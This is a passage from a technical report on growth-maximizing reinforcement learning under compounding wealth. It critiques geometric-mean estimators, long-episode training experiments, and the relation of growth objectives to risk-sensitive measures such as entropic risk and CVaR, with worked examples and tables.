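| 100 → 150 → 225 | 50, 75 | 125 | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 → 150 → 90 | 50, −60 | −10 | −3.2 | 0.949 |
| 100 → 60 → 36 | −40, −24 | −64 | −8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 → 15,000 → 9,000 | 5,000, −6,000 | −1,000 | −31.6 | 0.949 |
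| 10,000 → 10,100 → 10,201 | 100, 101 | 201 | 14.2 | 1.01 |

The rewards in a window add up to the change in wealth, so the estimator is a root of that change. Despite its name, it is not a mean of growth factors, and it depends on the agent's starting wealth. A rich enough agent that gains 1% per step scores higher than a poor one that gains 50%.

The root compresses large sums, and researchers had used similar functions before for other reasons. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) applied a signed square root to the Q-values of an Atari-playing agent to make learning more stable. Earlier agents had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so knocking down one pin in a bowling game earned as much as knocking down ten. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a logarithmic version called symlog, $\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which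 the DreamerV3 algorithm uses. Any benefit from the modified geometric mean could therefore come from compression and have nothing to do with growth.

Pohlen and colleagues, however, undo the compression before they add the next reward, and they prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged if nothing in the environment is random. Sheng and Baumann add the roots themselves. Suppose one policy earns 100 points in its first two-step window and nothing in the next, while another earns 36 points in each. Ignoring discounting, the first policy earns 100 points and its roots (10 and 0) sum to 10, while the second earns only 72 points but its roots (6 and 6) sum to 12. At $\lambda=1$ the agent would choose the second policy, although neither involves any risk.

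### When the estimator tracks growth

If wealth grows by a steady factor $g$ above 1, the estimator equals

$$\hat G_t=\left[W_t\,(g^N-1)\right]^{1/N},$$

which approaches $g$ as the window gets longer, because the influence of the starting wealth fades. This takes a long time. For 100 units that grow at the Kelly rate, a factor of 1.0062 per round, the estimator gives 1.12 for $N=2$, 1.26 for $N=5$, 1.046 for $N=100$ and 1.011 for $N=1000$. If wealth shrinks steadily, the estimator tends to −1 however fast the decline, so long windows cannot distinguish a slow loss from a fast one.

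Q-learning averages these scores over random outcomes, and this averaging matters more for what the agent learns. The table below, also calculated for this report, gives the constant stake with the highest expected score in the coin toss for a single window.

| Window length $N$ | Best stake according to the estimator | Growth rate at that stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −5.3% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.57% |
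| 5 | 0.18 | 0.57% |
| 100 | just under 0.05 | 0.22% |

The choice of $N$ also sets how cautious the agent is. At $N=1$ there is no root to take, so the agent bets everything, as it does under the usual objective. Windows of 2 and 5 steps, which Sheng and Baumann chose for their main tests, give stakes close to the Kelly fraction of 0.25. This looks like a coincidence of the game's numbers, because longer windows do not bring the stake any closer to that fraction. When $N$ is large, the high root makes every gain score about 1 and every loss about −1, so the agent mostly maximizes its chance of finishing the window ahead, and it does this best with very small stakes.

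Compressing losses can lead an agent to take a ruinous bet. Suppose an agent with 2,500 units can take a bet that, within a two-step window, has a 97% chance of gaining 4 units and a 3% chance of losing everything. The bet loses 71 units on average, and its long-run growth rate is minus infinity. But its expected score is $0.97\times2-0.03\times50=0.44$, so at $\lambda=1$ the agent prefers the bet to doing nothing, which scores 0.

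### Where non-ergodicity could enter

Sheng and Baumann assume finitely many states and actions, a reward that depends only on the state and action, and a chain that can reach every state from every other and has no fixed period. Under these assumptions, the reward's time average and expected value agree in the long run, by the theorem of Baumann and colleagues. The rewards are also bounded, so the return can grow at most in proportion to time. An agent that earns 5 points per step has 500 points after 100 steps and 5,000 after 1,000, so its percentage growth per step tends to zero. This is true of every policy with a positive average reward, so a compounding growth rate cannot be used to rank these policies. If growth means points per step instead, $G_\infty$ is the average reward, and the objective becomes the one that Krass, Filar and Sinha studied in 1992.

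The growth formula avoids this because its rewards are proportional to the return so far. In the investment example, the only states are "calm" and "turbulent", which form a well-behaved chain, while wealth compounds outside it. But the same state and action can earn a poor agent 5 units and a rich one 500, which violates the contraction proof's assumption about rewards. Adding wealth to the state would fix this but, as in the coin toss, would create infinitely many states. The growth formula and the contraction result therefore do not cover the same compounding problem.

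Sheng and Baumann also assume that an ergodicity transformation exists, but even the investment example does not meet the exact condition for one. Log wealth has a well-defined long-run growth rate, but its drift and noise still change whenever the market switches state. Since the algorithm never uses a transformation, this affects the justification for the method more than how it runs.

### The coin toss and the settings to tune

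Baumann and colleagues applied the method to the coin toss with $\lambda=1$ and report that it learned a winning policy. They show sample runs but do not give the learned stake or a median final wealth, so the result is hard to compare with those of the agents trained on log returns or learned transformations. A winning policy fits the calculation above, in which short windows lead to moderate stakes. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the expected return from the objective, so the experiment tests only the signed root, not the mixture. Sheng and Baumann varied $\lambda$ in two standard simulations, a lunar lander and a pole balanced on a cart, and report better results than ordinary multi-step Q-learning for most values.

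Baumann and colleagues name two new settings that a designer has to tune, $\lambda$ (which they misprint as $\gamma$) and $N$. Both are hard to choose in advance. $N$ controls both how far the agent looks ahead before it relies on its Q-values and which root it takes. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the rewards and on the discount factor. If the agent earns 1 point per step, $N=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the growth term outweighs the ordinary rewards only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.986. Sheng and Baumann also decide for each task whether successive windows overlap. So far the method works only with a discrete set of actions, so in a betting game the designer has to give the agent a list of stakes to choose from.

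## Can an agent learn to maximize growth simply by playing longer games?

The methods described so far change the agent's reward or its objective. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) keep both unchanged and make the training episodes longer. Their agent faces the same choice $M$ times in a row, and its wealth compounds between rounds. They report that agents trained on single rounds maximize expected wealth, while agents trained on repeated rounds come close to maximizing growth. This is puzzling, because the choice with the highest expected wealth is the same for every $M$.

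If the method works, the designer needs only a simulation that can repeat a choice and carry the agent's wealth forward, rather than a logarithm or a learned transformation.

### A safe gain against a gamble

In the first experiment, the agent chooses between two actions. The safe action multiplies its wealth by 1.2. The gamble multiplies it by 0.5 with probability $p$ and by 2 otherwise. The gamble is better when $p$ is near 0 and worse when $p$ is near 1. The value of $p$ at which an agent switches to the safe action shows what it is maximizing.

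For expected wealth, the switch comes where the mean factors are equal:

$$0.5\,p_E+2(1-p_E)=1.2\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_E=\frac{0.8}{1.5}\approx0.533 .$$

For growth, it comes where the mean logarithms are equal:

$$p_T\ln0.5+(1-p_T)\ln2=\ln1.2\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_T=\frac{\ln2-\ln1.2}{\ln2-\ln0.5}\approx0.368 .$$

Between these values, the two objectives favor different actions. At $p=0.45$, for example, the gamble raises wealth by an average of 32.5% per round, but its long-run growth is only about 7%, compared with 20% for the safe action.

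The same three researchers had already tried this in *Reinforcement Learning in Path-Dependent, Non-Ergodic Contexts* (2025), with agents that store their estimates in a table. Baumann and colleagues, whose 2026 paper the three co-wrote, describe two versions of the experiment. In one, the agent returns to the same state after every round, and repetition moved its switching point from about $p_E$ to about $p_T$. In the other, each round has its own state, and the switching point moved more slowly and only with *Monte Carlo* updates, which use the result of the whole episode instead of learning one step at a time.

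The 2026 version uses a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network. The network receives the agent's current wealth, which starts at 1, and the agent chooses again in every round. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for 10,000 episodes at each combination of $p$ and $M$, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of safe choices. With one round per episode, the switch was close to $p = 0.533$. As $M$ rose, the switch moved quickly towards 0.368 and took fewer repetitions than with the tabular agents.

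### Choosing a stake

The second experiment lets the agent invest any fraction $f$ of its wealth. The invested part triples with probability $p$ and otherwise shrinks to a fifth. An agent that maximizes expected wealth invests everything as soon as $p$ exceeds $0.8/2.8\approx0.286$. If a win adds $b$ units for each unit staked and a loss removes $a$ units, the Kelly fraction is $p/a-(1-p)/b$. Here $b=2$ and $a=0.8$, which gives

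$$f^*=\frac{p}{0.8}-\frac{1-p}{2}=1.75p-0.5 ,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Both policies therefore start investing at the same $p$, but the Kelly fraction rises gradually. It is 0.2 at $p=0.4$ and 0.375 at $p=0.5$, and it does not reach 1 until $p\approx0.857$.

Because the stake can take any value, Verbruggen and colleagues used an *actor-critic* agent. One network, the actor, chooses the stake, and another, the critic, predicts the result. As in PPO, stakes become more likely when their results exceed the prediction. The agent chooses one stake at the start of each episode, and the environment applies it in all $M$ rounds. The reward is the final wealth minus the initial 10 units. They trained 20 agents for 100,000 episodes at each value of $M$ (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20).

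With one round per episode, the agents came close to the all-or-nothing policy. As the number of rounds increased, their average squared distance from the Kelly formula fell. Verbruggen and colleagues describe the alignment as "near-perfect" and say it was already strong with few repetitions.

They also trained single agents on randomly chosen values of $p$, so each had to learn the whole curve. The learned stakes again approached the Kelly fraction as $M$ rose, but training was less stable and needed more episodes and longer games. In describing the short-game agents, they write that an expected-value strategy underestimates the best bet. This is odd, because a true expected-value maximizer never stakes less than the Kelly fraction. Some of those agents may have been maximizing neither expected value nor growth.

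Baumann and colleagues applied the same training to their coin toss, again with an actor-critic agent. They tested the agent in two ways, once with its learned stake held constant and once with its current wealth fed back into the network each round. The agent did better than one trained on single rounds in both tests, but they don't report the stake or the median final wealth.

### Expected wealth favours the same stake at every length

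At even odds, a constant stake of $f$ gives an expected final wealth of

$$\mathbb{E}[W_M]=10\,(1+0.6f)^M .$$

As in the coin toss, this is highest at $f=1$ no matter how long the game lasts. If the agent stakes less when the game is repeated, it must be failing to maximize its stated reward.

Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the change to the agent's experience. In a long game, nearly all the episodes it sees have typical outcomes, so it learns from those and not from the rare runs that account for most of the mean. For full bets over 20 rounds, the median run has 10 wins and ends with 0.06 units, while the mean is 120,893 units. About 87% of that mean comes from runs with 18 or more wins, which a fair coin produces about 20 times in 100,000 episodes. The table below, calculated for this report at even odds, gives these figures for each game length in the experiment.

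| Rounds | Mean, full stake | Mean, Kelly stake | Runs that carry most of the full-stake mean | Their share of the mean | Their number in 100,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 12.3 | 1 win | 94% | 50,000 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 15.0 | 2 wins | 88% | 25,000 |
| 5 | 105 | 27.6 | 4 or 5 wins | 97% | 18,750 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 76 | 9 or 10 wins | 87% | 1,074 |
| 20 | 120,893 | 579 | 18 or more wins | 87% | 20 |

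The last column assumes the agent bets everything in every episode. A real agent also tries other stakes, so it sees even fewer of these runs.

This explanation fails at $M=5$, where the important runs are common, so their scarcity cannot explain why a few repetitions were enough. Even at $M=20$, the agent doesn't need the 20 luckiest runs to prefer full bets. Without any runs of 18 or more wins, full bets would still average about 15,200 units, 26 times the Kelly stake's mean of 579. In 1,000 full-bet episodes, there is a 99.7% chance of at least one run with 16 or more wins, which is enough to lift their average above the Kelly mean. So an agent that kept a plain average for each stake would very probably still learn to bet everything.

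### Short memory

Neither agent keeps such averages. Each update changes an agent's network slightly, and later updates can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. Its estimates may therefore reflect far fewer episodes than it has played.

A short memory makes the sampling explanation more plausible for long games. Suppose an agent estimated the value of full bets from only its last 20 full-bet episodes. At $M=20$, those episodes would average more than the Kelly stake's 579 units only about a third of the time, so the agent would usually rate the Kelly stake higher, even after 100,000 episodes. But at $M=5$, they would usually average more than the Kelly stake's 27.6 units, so the memory would have to be even shorter to explain a strong effect.

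The DQN's final preferences may depend heavily on the last few gambles, because each update is large and uses only two transitions. Its learning rate is 0.8, compared with 0.001 in the actor-critic experiment. Both experiments use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so an ordinary DQN update can move a weight by roughly 0.8.

The DQN has a further problem if its reward is the change in wealth. (Verbruggen and colleagues also use "reward" for the growth factor.) The discount factor is 0.9, but safe play multiplies wealth by 1.2, so each round's discounted value is $0.9\times1.2=1.08$ times the previous round's. The printed algorithm adds the estimated value of the next state even in the last round of an episode. The Q-values then have no finite solution, and it is hard to say which policy the network should settle on.

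Rare runs also affect a DQN less directly because it learns from one round at a time. It sees many examples of both 0.5 and 2, so it can learn the odds without a long winning streak. In the tabular experiments with a separate state for each round, the switch moved only when the agent learned from whole episodes. The DQN's quick move to 0.368 with one-step updates is therefore unexpected, and its unusual training settings may partly explain it.

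### A loss that damps outliers

The loss listed for both neural-network experiments is *Smooth L1*, a measure of prediction error that squares errors smaller than 1 but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. An agent that minimizes squared error learns the mean outcome. With Smooth L1, a very large error shifts the estimate no more than an error of 1 does, so the estimate ends up near the median when outcomes are widely spread.

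The effect can be very large in a long game. If a network predicted the final wealth from full bets over 20 rounds at even odds, minimizing Smooth L1 would give an estimate of about 0.55 units instead of 120,893, according to a calculation made for this report. The estimate for the Kelly stake would be 76. A learner that compared these predictions would choose the Kelly stake, and further training would not change that choice.

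Neither agent works quite like this. The actor-critic's critic predicts a single number for the starting wealth, whatever the stake. Subtracting that number from every result makes learning less noisy but doesn't change which stakes the updates favour on average. The printed algorithm trains the critic with squared error, while the parameter table lists Smooth L1, so it is unclear which produced the results.

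In the DQN, the loss does act on the values of the two actions. With one round and an initial wealth of 1, it does not distort them near the expected-value switch. The gamble's average value there is 1.2, which differs from its two possible outcomes by 0.7 and 0.8, and both errors are below 1. This fits the observed switch near 0.533. When wealth is large, the errors exceed 1 and the estimate moves towards the more likely outcome of the next round. That outcome is a win whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so damping errors one round at a time should move the switch only to about 0.5, not to 0.368.

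Smooth L1 also cannot explain the 2025 results, because those agents updated tables of values instead of fitting a network. Adam might add some damping too, because with its usual settings a single huge gradient moves a weight by only about 32 times the learning rate in total. But that gradient also shrinks the ordinary updates after it, sometimes for thousands of episodes, so it is hard to predict whether Adam favours smaller or larger stakes.

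### Caution from exploration

An agent can also become cautious because of how it explores. The DQN uses an *ε-greedy* rule, choosing a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Here $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.05.

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies this rule in a game without compounding. One lever always pays 0, and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have the same expected payoff, but the probability that the agent chooses the safe lever tends to 1. This happens because the agent corrects overestimates of the risky lever faster than underestimates. It keeps pulling the lever while its average is above 0, which soon corrects an estimate that is too high, but it pulls the lever only when exploring if the average is below 0, so a low estimate can remain uncorrected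 for a long time.

Their proof assumes that exploration gradually disappears, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying both levers. In their simulations, agents were also temporarily cautious when the risky action had the higher mean, as it does in the Brussels gamble when $p$ is between $0.368$ and $0.533$. Longer games could strengthen this effect, because compounding spreads the outcomes further apart and a poor early estimate may take longer to correct.

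The evidence for this cause is weak, though. The DQN agents explored the same way at $M=1$ and still switched close to $p_E$. Their exploration rate never fell below 5%, so they had regular chances to correct a low estimate. The actor-critic doesn't use ε-greedy exploration, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

### Would more data undo the effect?

If the agents bet less because extreme runs are scarce, more data should restore their preference for full bets at any fixed $M$. With a million full-bet episodes of 20 rounds, the number of runs with 18 or more wins would rise from 20 to about 200. But the agent would have to retain what it learned from them. With a constant, high learning rate, it could play ten times as many episodes and still base its estimates on the most recent few. Researchers would also need to lower the learning rate or use larger batches.

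Sornette's *Large deviations and portfolio optimization* showed that the number of runs needed to observe the mean return grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and grows faster for larger stakes. With too few runs, a learner therefore underestimates the mean return most for large stakes, which pushes it towards smaller ones.

For returns that compound continuously, Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, estimate when this begins. The average of $N$ runs follows the expected value until about

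$$t_c=\frac{2\ln N}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the volatility. After that, the luckiest run dominates the average. With 100,000 runs of full bets at even odds, the formula gives about 13 rounds. It assumes many small changes, however, and this game has only two large ones. Counting the actual winning runs gives about 25 rounds, and each tenfold increase in data adds only about five more. For a game of 100 rounds, an agent would need around $10^{20}$ episodes to sample the runs that carry the mean.

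The return to full bets might not be smooth either. The teaching notes *Random multiplicative processes* point out that, as the number of trials grows, simulated averages fluctuate strongly before they converge, because each rare event shifts them a lot. Agents trained on an intermediate amount of data could end up with very different stakes.

A simple experiment would show whether random outcomes are responsible at all. For each stake, researchers could replace the sampled final wealth with its exact expected value, $10(1+0.6f)^M$ at even odds. An agent that still chose the Kelly stake would have some other problem with its training. If it now bet everything, they could return to random outcomes and change one part of the method at a time:

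- Lowering the learning rate and adding episodes would test for scarcity and short memory.
- Replacing Smooth L1 with squared error would test for damping by the loss.
- Training on choices made entirely at random would test whether the DQN's caution comes from exploration. Haupt and Narayanan also propose two corrections that researchers could try, which are to give more weight to payoffs from actions the agent was unlikely to choose, or to add a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions.

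Until someone runs these tests, a designer cannot count on long games alone to produce growth-optimal behaviour. Baumann and colleagues trained a PPO agent on a compounding game and rewarded it for changes in wealth, and it still chose ruinous stakes.

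## How does maximizing growth differ from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning?

*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* optimizes a measure of the return distribution other than its mean, usually one that gives bad outcomes extra weight. It was developed long before anyone proposed training agents on growth rates. Growth maximization is a special case of one family of these objectives, the case where the agent is indifferent to risk in the logarithm of its wealth. It looks cautious only because the logarithm counts a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

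### Exponential utility, variance and the worst outcomes

One round of the coin toss is enough to compare the main objectives. The agent has 100 units and stakes a fraction $F$ of them, so it ends the round with a return $R$ of either $100+50F$ or $100-40F$.

Howard and Matheson brought *exponential utility* to Markov decision processes in 1972. Its modern form is the *entropic risk measure*,

$$\rho_\beta(R)=\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right].$$

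A negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the measure becomes the expected return. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\beta$ converts the result back into points. For example, a gamble that pays 0 or 10 points with equal probability has a mean of 5, but at $\beta=-0.1$ it is worth only 3.8, so the agent would rather have 4 points for certain. If returns are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the measure equals $\mu+\tfrac12\beta\sigma^2$. (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, leave out the factor of one half.)

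In the coin toss, the best stake satisfies $e^{90\beta F}=0.8$. At $\beta=-0.01$ this gives $F=0.248$, almost exactly the Kelly fraction.

A *mean-variance* objective subtracts a penalty from the expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-c\,\mathrm{Var}(R)=100+5F-c\,(45F)^2 .$$

With $c=0.005$, the best stake is 0.247. However, penalizing variance also penalizes unexpectedly large gains. At the same $c$, an agent would turn down a free ticket that pays 1,000 units with probability one half, because the ticket adds 500 to the mean and 250,000 to the variance.

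*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $\alpha$ is 50%, CVaR counts only tails in the coin toss, so the agent doesn't bet. A larger $\alpha$ includes some of the wins, but CVaR is linear in the stake $F$, so the best stake jumps from 0 to 1 when $\alpha$ passes 90%.

The table below, calculated for this report, gives the best stake for a single round at two levels of wealth.

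| Objective | Setting | Best stake with 100 units | Best stake with 10,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected return | none | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic risk measure | $\beta=-0.01$ | 0.248 | 0.0025 |
| Mean-variance | $c=0.005$ | 0.247 | 0.0025 |
| CVaR | worst 50% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR | worst 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Growth | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The entropic and mean-variance agents bet about 25 units however rich they are. Their bets match the Kelly fraction at 100 units because of how $\beta$ and $c$ were chosen, and stop matching it when wealth changes. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because doubling every outcome doubles the CVaR. This scaling is one of the properties that define a *coherent* risk measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the entropic measure is not coherent.

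Verbruggen and colleagues suggest that penalizing variance approximately maximizes growth when returns compound. This holds for the variance of the percentage gain in one round, since growth is roughly the mean gain minus half that variance, but not for the variance of final wealth. After 100 rounds at the Kelly fraction, mean wealth is 346 and the variance is about 289,000. If the score is mean wealth minus $c$ times the variance, with $c=0.005$, the Kelly fraction scores about −1,100, while not betting scores 100.

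### Growth as one value of a risk parameter

So the choice of quantity matters at least as much as the choice of risk measure. Suppose the agent applies the entropic measure to log wealth instead of wealth. If $g$ is the factor by which wealth grows in a round, then $e^{\theta\ln g}=g^\theta$, and the objective per round becomes

$$\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}\left[g^\theta\right],$$

with $\theta$ in the role of $\beta$. At $\theta=1$ this is the logarithm of the mean factor, so the agent maximizes expected wealth. For small $\theta$ it is approximately

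$$\mathbb{E}[\ln g]+\frac\theta2\mathrm{Var}(\ln g),$$

which approaches the time-average growth rate as $\theta$ goes to 0. Growth maximization is therefore *risk-neutral about log wealth*. If two policies have the same growth rate, a growth maximizer is indifferent between them, even if one spreads its runs much more widely.

By the same measure, an agent that maximizes expected wealth is risk-seeking. When the agent bets all its wealth on the coin toss, the average change in log wealth is −0.053 and half its variance is 0.105. Their sum is 0.052, close to the logarithm of the mean factor, $\ln1.05\approx0.049$. Expected wealth grows by 5% because the variance term, which rewards volatility, outweighs the negative growth rate.

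For $\theta$ below 1, the best stake in the coin toss satisfies

$$\frac{1+0.5F}{1-0.4F}=1.25^{1/(1-\theta)},$$

unless this would require a stake above 1. The table, also calculated here, lists the results. Its last column is explained further below.

| $\theta$ | Best stake | Time-average growth per round | Growth of expected wealth per round | Implied chance of heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
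| 1 | 1 | −5.3% | 5% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5% | 56% |
| near 0 | 0.25 | 0.62% | 1.25% | 50% |
| −1 | 0.125 | 0.47% | 0.62% | 47% |
| −3 | 0.062 | 0.27% | 0.31% | 46% |

An agent with $\theta$ above 0.5 eventually loses nearly everything, and from about 0.76 upwards it bets all its wealth. The bounded reward that Zarov and colleagues used to train their language model also belongs to this family. Their $\theta$ of 0.2582 lies between maximizing growth and maximizing expected wealth, so the agent bets 34% of its wealth.

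With a constant stake, the value per round does not depend on the number of rounds. The rounds are independent, so each one multiplies the expectation by the same factor, $\mathbb{E}[g^\theta]$.

### The same family in asset management

Finance researchers were using this family more than twenty years before Baumann and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning. Bielecki and Pliska (1999), in *Risk-Sensitive Dynamic Asset Management*, studied a portfolio whose expected returns depend on economic factors such as interest rates and dividend yields. Their investor maximizes

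$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{\theta T}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[V_T^{\,\theta}\right],$$

where $V_T$ is the value of the portfolio at time $T$. (They write the risk parameter differently: theirs is $-2\theta$.) They identify the case $\theta=0$ as the Kelly criterion and consider it too aggressive for most investors.

If the portfolio follows the continuous model of compounding with drift $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, the objective is exactly

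$$\mu-\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac\theta2\sigma^2 .$$

A portfolio with a drift of 8% and a volatility of 20% has a growth rate of 6%. An investor with $\theta=-1$ subtracts another 2 points and values the portfolio as much as a guaranteed growth rate of 4%. Volatility lowers this value twice, first because it reduces growth and then because the investor dislikes uncertainty about growth.

Their formula for the best portfolio also explains the stakes in the table. With one risky asset and cash that earns no interest, the investor invests a share of $\mu/\left[(1-\theta)\sigma^2\right]$ in the asset. This is half the Kelly fraction at $\theta=-1$ and a quarter of it at $\theta=-3$. The stakes for the coin toss are in nearly the same proportions.

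In *Risk sensitive asset allocation*, Bielecki, Pliska and Sherris (2000) compare the approach with Harry Markowitz's mean-variance theory, in which an investor trades off the mean return over one period against its variance. Varying $\theta$ gives a similar trade-off between long-run growth and the long-run variance of log wealth. In their model, the best strategy for an infinite horizon is also best for any finite one, but they still recommend maximizing expected utility if the investor has a definite end date.

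With probability one, an agent with $\theta=-1$ will eventually fall behind one that bets the Kelly fraction. Its extra caution therefore needs some justification other than long-run growth. One is that the investor simply dislikes fluctuations. Another is doubt about the odds, which a mathematical identity makes precise. For negative $\theta$,

$$\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}_P\left[g^\theta\right]=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln g]+\frac{1}{|\theta|}D(Q\,\|\,P)\right\},$$

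where $P$ contains the assumed probabilities, $Q$ is any alternative set, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent maximizes growth against an opponent who may change the odds, but who pays a price that rises with the size of the change. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, use a version of this identity for whole decision processes, in which the opponent changes the probabilities of moving between states.

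The last column of the table gives the opponent's coin. At $\theta=-1$ the coin lands heads 47% of the time, and 12.5% is exactly the Kelly fraction for that coin. Positive values of $\theta$ instead load the coin in the agent's favour. At $\theta=1$ it lands heads five times in seven, which is the same coin that accounts for the expected wealth in the original game.

### Was the test of exponential utility fair?

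Baumann and colleagues compared their approach with exponential utility, but they applied the exponential to the return, which in the coin toss is wealth. They began with theory and asked which dynamics would make $h(R)=\beta e^{\beta R}$ an ergodicity transformation. To answer this, they assumed that $h$ has constant drift and noise and solved for the return. Leaving out the noise and starting from a return of 0, the solution is

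$$R_t=\frac1\beta\ln\left(1+\frac{\mu t}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the drift of $h$. They conclude that the exponential suits returns that are logarithmic in time. Their example is a robot arm that moves towards a target and receives the negative distance to it as a reward. The arm covers most of the distance quickly and then makes slower progress, and the exponential makes up for the slowdown.

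For positive $\beta$ this is correct. With $\beta=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, the return is 0.69 after 10 steps and only 2.4 after 100. But in the risk-averse case, where $\beta$ is negative, $h$ is always negative, so like the bounded transformation $-1/R$ it cannot keep growing at a constant rate. Baumann and colleagues recommend the risk-averse form for returns that drift upwards, but over a long run it fits returns that drift downwards more and more slowly. The robot arm's return behaves this way because it is a sum of negative distances that shrink as the arm gets closer. Their published solution has absolute-value bars inside the logarithm, which hide this difference between positive and negative $\beta$.

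They then trained agents on the coin toss with various values of $\beta$. The risk-averse agents consistently learned not to bet at all. They did better than the agent trained on raw wealth, whose policy led to ruin, but much worse than the agents trained on log returns or learned transformations. The risk-seeking version failed because its numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

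Both results depend heavily on the units of wealth. An agent with negative $\beta$ should bet $0.248/|\beta|$ units in every round, as long as it can afford to. At $\beta=-1$ that is a quarter of a unit out of 100, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The rewards would also be hard to learn from, because $e^{-100}$ is about $4\times10^{-44}$. At $\beta=-0.01$ the best bet is 25 units, so a stake of zero would result from failed training rather than from the objective. At $\beta=1$, the exponential of wealth overflows double precision once wealth exceeds about 709 units, and an agent that bets everything passes that level after five heads in a row.

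Even with a well-chosen $\beta$ and perfect training, the exponential of wealth would be a poor objective for this game. An agent that bets 25 units every round gains an average of about 1.24 units per round, or 1,240 over 1,000 rounds if it can always afford the bet, while the median for the Kelly fraction is almost 50,000. Baumann and colleagues expected this, since returns in the coin toss grow exponentially and not logarithmically.

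But the test doesn't show that risk-sensitive learning as such fails when returns compound. When the exponential is applied to log wealth, it becomes $W^\theta$, which gives moderate stakes for any $\theta$ near or below 0 and doesn't overflow with ordinary settings. At $\theta=-1$, 100 units become 0.01. A fairer experiment would train PPO on this objective for several values of $\theta$ and compare the results with training on the log-return reward.

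In defence of the original test, standard risk-sensitive algorithms apply the exponential to the sum of rewards, and an engineer who used one without further thought would get the same poor result. The engineer has to know that returns compound to choose log wealth instead. The ergodicity argument helps the engineer choose that quantity, and the risk parameter then sets how much variation in it the agent should tolerate.

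### What dynamic programming can optimize

The entropic measure has a practical advantage over most alternatives because an agent can optimize it one step at a time. *Dynamic programming* does this by finding the best action for the last step, then using that action's value to find the best one for the step before, and so on.

For the entropic measure, the value of an action that earns a fixed reward $r(s,a)$ is

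$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\left(\beta\max_{a'}q(s',a')\right).$$

Suppose an action earns 2 points and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. The ordinary Bellman equation gives the action a value of 7, but an exponential utility with $\beta=-0.1$ gives it a value of $2+3.8=5.8$. The 2 points can be added separately because an exponential turns sums into products. Baier and colleagues note that maximizing a risk-averse exponential utility is the same as minimizing the expected product of transformed rewards. Points the agent has already earned are therefore a common factor and cannot change the best action.

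Marthe and colleagues proved that hardly anything else works. In problems with a finite number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous measures of the total return that dynamic programming can optimize exactly are the exponential utilities, with the mean as a special case. (Here "continuous" means that a small shift in the distribution causes only a small change in the measure.) They derive this from two properties that any such measure must have:

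- **Translation.** Adding the same number of points to every outcome must not reverse a preference.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers one distribution to another, it must still do so when both are mixed in equal proportion with a third.

An agent that maximizes expected log wealth in the additive game refuses the bet when its wealth is below 200 units and accepts it when its wealth is above 200, because the logarithm of an additive return lacks the translation property.

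CVaR lacks the independence property, so an agent may change its mind halfway through a task. Suppose it cares about the worst 80% of outcomes and has to choose between 4 points for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble scores $(0.5\cdot0+0.3\cdot10)/0.8=3.75$, so it takes the 4 points. Now suppose a coin toss comes first, and the agent gets 20 points for heads but faces the same choice after tails. If it plans ahead before the toss, the two plans score

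$$\frac{0.5\cdot4+0.3\cdot20}{0.8}=10\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.25\cdot0+0.25\cdot10+0.3\cdot20}{0.8}\approx10.6 ,$$

so it plans to gamble. Before the toss, all the outcomes after tails belong to the worst 80%, and only their average matters. After tails, the agent drops the best fifth of what remains and prefers the certain 4 points.

An agent can still optimize CVaR by dynamic programming if it adds its total reward so far to the state, a method that Marthe and colleagues credit to Bäuerle and Ott. This total adds a continuous dimension to the problem, which then takes much more computation to solve.

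When wealth compounds, changes in log wealth add up, so the theorem applies to them directly. The exponential utilities of log wealth are the $\theta$ family, which therefore contains every continuous measure of log wealth that dynamic programming can optimize without tracking wealth. Growth is the risk-neutral member of this family, and ordinary algorithms can maximize it because they only need to add up expected log returns.

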